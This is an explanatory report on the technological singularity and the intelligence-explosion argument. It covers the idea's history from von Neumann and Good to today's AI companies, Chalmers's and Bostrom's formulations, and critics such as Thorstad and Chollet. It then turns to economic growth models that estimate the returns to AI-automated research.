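# The technological singularity argument and how to judge who is an expert on it

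## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. The best-known argument for expecting one concerns artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems become good at AI research, they can help build better AI systems, which can in turn help build even better ones, and advances that once took years might take months. Some people who accept the argument think the singularity is decades away, while a few say it has already begun. Sceptics expect shortages of something, such as chips, electricity or good ideas, to limit the process well before that point.

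For most of its history, the idea was confined to a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and online forums. Since 2025, the largest AI companies have treated a version of it as a plan.

### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a much stronger one in each.

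One school, whose best-known member is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change keeps accelerating because each advance helps produce further ones, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few. In the strong version of this view, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that are regular enough for forecasters to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

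Another school focuses on prediction. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Human brains have produced all technology so far, so past experience of invention stops being a guide once something smarter does the inventing. In the strong version of this argument, nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do without being equally clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not predict its moves could still predict, with some confidence, that it would win. Similarly, people may be able to predict some things about a future shaped by superhuman minds without knowing its details.

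The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so if technology can produce greater intelligence, the output of the process becomes its input. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. AI then reaches superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, before physical limits stop the process.

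Yudkowsky points out that the schools' core claims support one another, but their stronger claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) to the year 2099 has to assume that smarter-than-human machines will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up chip design. Evidence for one school also does not necessarily support another. Decades of steadily cheaper computing are good evidence that progress follows smooth curves, but little evidence about whether AI research done by AI would compound.

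People still mix the three schools. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew on all three within a couple of pages. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", called AI-assisted research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and described the whole of progress as "one smooth curve".

The intelligence explosion is the main subject from here on. It is the only one of the three with a mechanism whose parts people can examine and measure, and it is the one the AI companies have adopted.

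### From von Neumann to the AI companies

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, a founder of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and mentions no thinking machines. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

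Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the mechanism. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963 and the amended version to May 1964. Good's abstract is mostly about a theory of how the brain works rather than the explosion. It also includes a guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are, broadly, artificial neural networks.

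Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its present meaning in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. Without that, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought such intelligence could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain, and that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building pure AI. The argument has since narrowed to AI.

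Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which they trace to writings from 2001 and 2008. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's idea as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by reinvesting what it has. Kurzweil brought the singularity to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the intelligence explosion a book-length academic treatment and turned attention to whether people could control the result.

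Over time, writers stopped keeping the names distinct. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity". They cited Kurzweil and Vinge, though Yudkowsky had elsewhere placed the two in separate schools.

Companies quickly adopted the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026). *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence that raised more than 650 million dollars from investors within a few months.

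*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet". Others use the term for any loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The wider sense is more useful for following the argument, because such a loop can speed up research long before it runs without humans.

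Altman's own use of "singularity" shows how loose the word remains. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took to mean that AI could now improve itself. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and that neither had happened. By December Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and calling for limits on how far and how fast full self-improvement may go, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. His wording had moved the singularity from the present to the future in under five months. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and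 without one no observation could refute either statement.

### Training, compute, algorithms and agents

Explaining the claim about AI research takes a few technical terms. Current AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. Software feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for completing whole tasks, such as writing a working program.

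Compute means the amount of calculation available or used, and loosely the chips that perform it. Training a model and running it afterwards both take compute. Researchers also use compute, called experimental compute, to test ideas before they commit to a full training run.

Algorithms, in this context, are the methods engineers use to design a model, train it and prepare its data. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of ability requires, and it has improved a great deal. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective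 compute.

An AI agent is a model set up to take actions as well as answer questions. Given a goal, it can write code, run it, read the result and choose the next step without a person approving each move. Anthropic says its own staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents edit entire files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

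AI could speed up its own development through better algorithms, which require ideas, programming and experiments. An agent that can do that work raises algorithmic efficiency, and a company can use the gain in its next model on the chips it already owns. More chips would require factories and power stations, which take years to build.

### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant, as money does at a fixed rate of interest. Exponential growth eventually produces huge numbers, but no point on the curve is special. As Altman observed, the curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from wherever one stands. Steady exponential growth therefore has no date that anyone could single out as the singularity.

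Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. How it shrinks greatly affects how long a quantity takes to reach a given size. The table gives this time in months under three invented rules, all with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Size (start = 1) | Every doubling takes 12 months | Doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … months | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
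|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| 64 | 72 | 29.4 | 23.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |

If each doubling takes 12 months divided by its number in the sequence (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), growth speeds up forever, but the quantity is finite on every date because the waiting times add up past any limit. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waits add up to 24 months. The size after *t* months then fits the formula 24/(24 − *t*), which divides by zero at month 24. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and a growth equation that reaches one at a definite date has a finite-time singularity. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the sensible reading is that some limit the equation leaves out, such as heat or the supply of chips,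 slows growth before month 24.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this last case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This report uses the broader and more common meaning, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. This requires the doubling time to get short enough for long enough, but it doesn't require infinite capabilities. The same economists also distinguish self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing hardware. If a company doubles its staff and chips every year, its doubling times may well shrink, but the extra spending may be the only reason.

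METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step from a slower exponential to a faster one, and one change of pace is not enough to show which. A handful of data points can also easily mislead. In Anthropic's own examples, its models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The first jump is roughly four and a half doublings and the second is three, so judging by those three models alone, the doubling time got longer.

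### What readers can check for themselves

Anyone can do arithmetic of this kind, but much of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research is not public. METR assessed this at Anthropic in 2026, in a report the company had commissioned, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts this and adds that the company was then days away from selling shares to the public.

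Specialists disagree, so asking them does not settle the question either. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that solutions already exist for every obstacle to self-improving AI and only need refining. Zitong Yang, who had just defended a Stanford doctorate on the subject and was about to start work at OpenAI, answered that humans still choose what the AI should improve, and that AI is still poor at judging the quality of its own results.

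A reader deciding what to believe therefore has to ask how well reasoning and public evidence support the argument for an intelligence explosion, and whose judgement to trust on the points the reader cannot check.

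## The argument from smarter machines to still smarter machines

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in three sentences, and most of the later debate is about steps he skipped. The full argument has five steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
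4. That better machine is a better designer in turn, and so is each of its successors.
5. The improvements are large enough, and come fast enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a forecast. Step 2 is hard to dispute, although turning a design into a working machine also takes factories and experiments. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why it follows, in step 3, that the machine can outdo itself. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the things people can design. A machine that can improve on anything people can design must therefore be able to improve on itself, provided a better machine is possible.

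This reasoning works only once, because Good defined only the first machine as better than people at everything, including design. Step 4 has to assume that the second machine is a better designer than the first. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in current research in their survey of self-improving AI systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*. A system can keep getting better at its tasks while the procedure that improves it stays the same, and gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next. The only support for step 5 in Good's passage is the word "unquestionably".

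An earlier version of the argument requires less of the machine. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in an online collection, Good wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design an even better one. It only has to be good at designing machines, even if it can't outdo anyone at poetry or diplomacy. Such a machine is much closer to what AI companies are now trying to build.

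### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divided the argument into stages by defining three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within 30 years.

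He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, depends on how people get to AI. Some methods of making an intelligent being cannot be improved to make a more intelligent one. Parents cannot get a genius by getting better at having children, and a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But engineers can get more capable systems from machine learning by improving the learning method or continuing the training. Today's leading systems come from training, so the premise looks safer now than it did in 2010. It would be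 odd if evolution had only just reached the maximum possible intelligence, though a critic could still suppose that humans are at or near it.

The third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, is the step where the intelligence explosion occurs. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine, so the thesis needs to hold for only a few dozen generations.

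Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), also a philosopher, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers's example also relies on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Thorstad is right. The Turing example cannot support a claim about dozens of successive generations, and the proportionality thesis remains an assumption.

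Chalmers qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of motivation. He thought the last of these was the most likely. Humans might decide against building AI+, and AI+ might decide against building its own replacement. When he raised a government ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop such machines first.

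Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, and he counts shortages of resources among them, though he admits that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the means to use it is blurry. Someone who expects a shortage of chips or electricity to stop the process can therefore accept his conclusion and still expect no intelligence explosion.

### Gains that never stop and never add up to much

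Even if every machine builds a better one, without end, an intelligence explosion need not follow, because the gains can shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, the second gains 10 points, the third gains 5, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 120. The table compares this rule with three others that also start with a gain of 10.

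| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (half the previous gain) | 119.98 | just under 120 | 120 |
| 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 … (10 divided by the generation number) | 129 | 152 | none |
| 10 points every time | 200 | 1,100 | none |
| 10% of the current level | 259 | about 1.4 million | none |

Chalmers raises a version of the first case, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compound to about 21% in total. The second case looks similar for the first few generations but grows without limit. It still isn't an explosion, because the score takes more than 12,000 generations to double. Someone who saw only the first two gains, 10 and then 5, could not tell which sequence they were seeing.

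The table counts generations but doesn't show how long each one takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, calls the time taken to go once round the loop the "generation time". A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If it never falls below some minimum, such as the weeks or months it takes to train a new model, no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and fast enough for an explosion in the ordinary sense.

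Chalmers offers speed as a partial answer to shrinking gains. A machine that designs faster chips and then runs on them does its next round of work sooner, even if it is no cleverer. He treats this "speed explosion" as logically separate from an intelligence explosion. He argues that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects.

### Bostrom's ratio

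In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the contest between effort and difficulty into one relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that each doubling of its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, the rate of improvement also doubles, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves, the rate quadruples, which leads to a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance doubles, the extra effort only cancels the extra difficulty, and progress is linear.

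Bostrom considered a rapid transition from human-level machines to superintelligence likely. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, gives his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expected low recalcitrance, meaning that further improvement would be easy, partly because a new human-level machine could quickly absorb vast amounts of text and move to more hardware. In the group's discussion, one participant objected that developers would probably have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Developers have followed that pattern so far, training models on enormous collections of text, and on as many chips as they can afford, well before the models match people at everything.

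Bostrom's historical evidence is Moore's law. If computers doubled in capability every 18 months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant, each further unit of capability must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since each doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of capability. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. Measured per transistor, recalcitrance therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, even though the effort per doubling rose.

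Thorstad's other objection is stronger. Between 1972 and 2022, the transistor count of the best chips grew 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts, Moore's law is poor evidence that intelligence gets easier to increase. Bostrom's relation cannot be used to make predictions until someone defines a unit of intelligence.

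### Objections to the logic

Some critics reject the argument's premise that minds can be ranked at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against a "linear model" on which every intelligent being has a rough place on a single scale. A very capable AI may fail at an obvious task, and a high score on an IQ test is no evidence of ability at anything else.

Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. People must also already be able to build machines that have more of it than they do. Other abilities then increase only to the extent that they correlate with the first. The reply works, but it narrows the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability might bring rapid progress in science but much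 less in, say, diplomacy, so each case needs its own evidence.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is scaled. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some stretched or squeezed version of that measure. For example, if a system scores 50%, 75% and 87.5% on successive versions of a test, its gains are shrinking towards a ceiling of 100%, but its error rate is halving each time, which looks like steady exponential progress. Chalmers answers that the scale must match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence, which is reasonable but vague. A better scale is how much useful AI research a system can do, because that determines the size of the next step in the feedback loop.

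François Chollet, who created a widely used software library for building neural networks, attacked the concept of general intelligence more directly in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence exists only in relation to a particular problem. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

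The theorem does not support this. It covers "all possible problems", including worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next toss. The real world has patterns, and some methods find them in a wide range of situations. MIRI's example is an 18th-century rule that puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. Four heads in four tosses gives 5/6. The rule requires no prior knowledge of the coin, gives a good estimate of almost any bias within a couple of hundred tosses, and does little harm if the coin is fair. People can spot more patterns than this rule can, and a machine might spot more than people can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was also unimpressed by Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial.

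Chollet argued, more fundamentally, that a mind needs a body, a culture and problems to work on. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. An AI with a superhuman brain would likewise be held back by its surroundings. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no human games to study and surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. A mind does need experience, but it may need only a little or be able to get it quickly. The example is limited because a game of Go takes almost no computing to simulate and always ends with a clear result. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster, but deciding which research question is worth a month of computing is not.

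Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have taken over the world. But all human brains are about the same size and run at about the same speed, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a much larger or faster mind could do. As MIRI observes, nobody could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzees. Chollet's inference therefore fails, but that doesn't show that anyone can build such a mind.

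### Objections that depend on a quantity

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts the growth that the argument predicts after that, and thinks a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs unusually good evidence. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Whether his objections defeat the argument depends on the values of certain quantities.

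Thorstad first argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. That seems right, but in an intelligence explosion the amount of research effort grows too. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include the falling productivity he describes.

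Bottlenecks limit how much machines can accelerate AI research. If a job takes ten hours and a machine can speed up only nine of them, the job will still take at least an hour, however fast the machine becomes. The limit for AI research depends on how much of the work machines can't speed up. MIRI answers that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially and did not run out of wheat in the Middle Ages. But finding a way around a bottleneck can take decades, which would be too slow for an intelligence explosion that is supposed to take months.

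Physical limits will eventually end any intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which world population would reach infinity by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it was then. Growth slowed instead. Forethought accepts that something similar would happen to AI, but points out that growth can still cover an enormous range before it levels off. We therefore need to estimate how far the ceiling is above human ability, and Chalmers sees little reason to think the distance is small.

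The gap between hardware and intelligence is harder to assess. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear improvements in performance. For the two games, at least, whether the improvement is linear depends on the scale. Forethought notes that the Elo rating, the usual measure of players' strength, is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Neither measure shows how much additional research a better AI would do.

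Chollet's other main claim was that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. His chief example is science, where each discovery helps with later ones. He argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, while understanding has advanced at a roughly steady pace. Physics, for instance, did not get 50 times better between 1940 and 1990. He later generalized the point in the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, saying that recursive self-improvement is real but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

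The 2012 essay also contains a small model of a self-improving AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but each is less important than the last by a constant factor, so the total gain approaches a ceiling and progress slows toward zero, as in the 10, 5, 2.5 sequence. This conclusion follows directly from the constant factor, which Chollet took from a simulation where successive researchers choose from a fixed pool of discoveries. But the factor isn't constant in the simulation. The first three researchers make contributions worth 801, 310 and 246 points on average, a fall of 61% followed by one of only 21%. A fixed pool must still run out, but Chollet acknowledges that a large enough one could permit exponential progress at first. He also told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

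MIRI broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, and blames this on how people organise research. It rejects the wider claim that self-improving systems cannot sustain exponential growth, because the world economy has sustained it. That is a good counterexample, although exponential economic growth is still far from an intelligence explosion.

The two sides differ most over how much the speed of human thinking limits AI research, and neither based its view on measurements. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck". MIRI imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting for experiments.

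## The feedback loop as an equation, and when it accelerates

Economists have long asked whether growing research effort can make up for ideas getting harder to find. Most recent attempts to quantify an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. When applied to AI, the equation tracks algorithmic efficiency, which people can measure at least roughly, unlike the intelligence in Bostrom's relation.

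### Research done by people

The equation, in which the sign ^ marks a power, is:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start. At A = 4, a given level of ability takes a quarter of the compute it took at first. |
| dA/dt | How fast A is rising |
| L | Research labour |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice the labour means twice the speed. |
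| β (beta) | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises |
| k | A constant that fixes the units |

Extra labour rarely speeds up progress proportionally, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 62%. A positive β represents the rising difficulty that Thorstad described in drug research.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the speed of progress in percentage terms:

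growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed staff and a positive β, growth slows as *A* rises. At β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *L*. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of research effort then quadruples efficiency if *r* is 2 and raises it by 41% if *r* is 0.5.

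While people do all the research, even a high *r* does not lead to an explosion, because better algorithms do not produce more researchers.

### Research done by AI

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research, and that the company's stock of chips stays the same. If efficiency doubles, so that each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, or L = cA, where *c* is another constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

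growth rate of A = K × A^(λ−β)

*K* combines the two constants. *A* now appears once, with an exponent that rises with λ and falls with β. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement adds less research labour than the next round needs, and growth slows.

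For example, if β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.5 that factor is about 0.71, so the doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and so on. At *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.23, so they take 6, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months. The table gives the total months needed to reach a given efficiency.

| Efficiency (start = 1) | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
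|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 12 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 22.5 | 18 | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| 32 | 47.5 | 30 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | 182 | 60 | 34.8 | 19.8 |
| about 1 million | 1,635 | 120 | 43.5 | 20.5 |
| infinity | never | never | 46.4 | 20.5 |

After two doublings, the four columns are only about three months apart, so early data would barely separate them.

No real system can follow the last column to the end. At *r* = 1.5, the 20th doubling would take about six hours and the 30th about 11 minutes, but going once round the loop takes far longer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that training runs can last three months or more. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also write that researchers have to solve some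 problems in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that *r* must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

Whether growth reaches infinity also depends on the form of equation economists chose. In Jones's equation, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, so any *r* above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a similar equation, dA/dt = A × log A, in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. As in the earlier sequence of doublings lasting 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, growth speeds up forever but never reaches infinity. Evidence that *r* is above 1 today is therefore evidence that growth will accelerate for a while, but it is little help in predicting whether growth will eventually reach infinity.

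### The jump in labour at the start

*r* determines whether progress keeps speeding up after full automation. How much faster research gets on the day AI takes over depends instead on how many AI researchers the company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate this from tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, close to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

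Such a jump could matter more than *r*. If the new workforce makes research only ten times faster, because it has to wait for experiments, each duration in the table shrinks by a factor of ten. Even at *r* = 0.7, efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in 18 months, and the slowdown would become obvious only after that. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion driven by software. But if an explosion just means years of advances in months, a big enough jump could produce one even if *r* stayed below 1, so a low *r* is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks.

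The equation also assumes that labour grows in proportion to efficiency. This is exactly right if *A* measures how cheaply a company can run a model of a given ability. But if *A* measures how cheaply the company can train one, a gain produces cleverer AI researchers instead of more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in this case too, but call the assumption questionable. Ord thinks the equation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

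### How researchers estimate r

If growth has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared these growth rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so *r* was probably above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for *r* as 1 to 4 and lists another team's estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

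The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of papers published each year in a field as a measure of research effort and combines it with existing estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had improved. Its central estimate of *r* is 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and Chan and colleagues summarise the central estimates for all three fields as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models excludes values below 1: 0.73 to 2.09 for vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

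Chan and colleagues then calculated what such values would mean for the pace of progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from today's pace, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Multiplying the growth rate by ten takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, or about 17 months. By then, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. This result holds only if automation is full, *r* stays where it is, and no other bottleneck appears.

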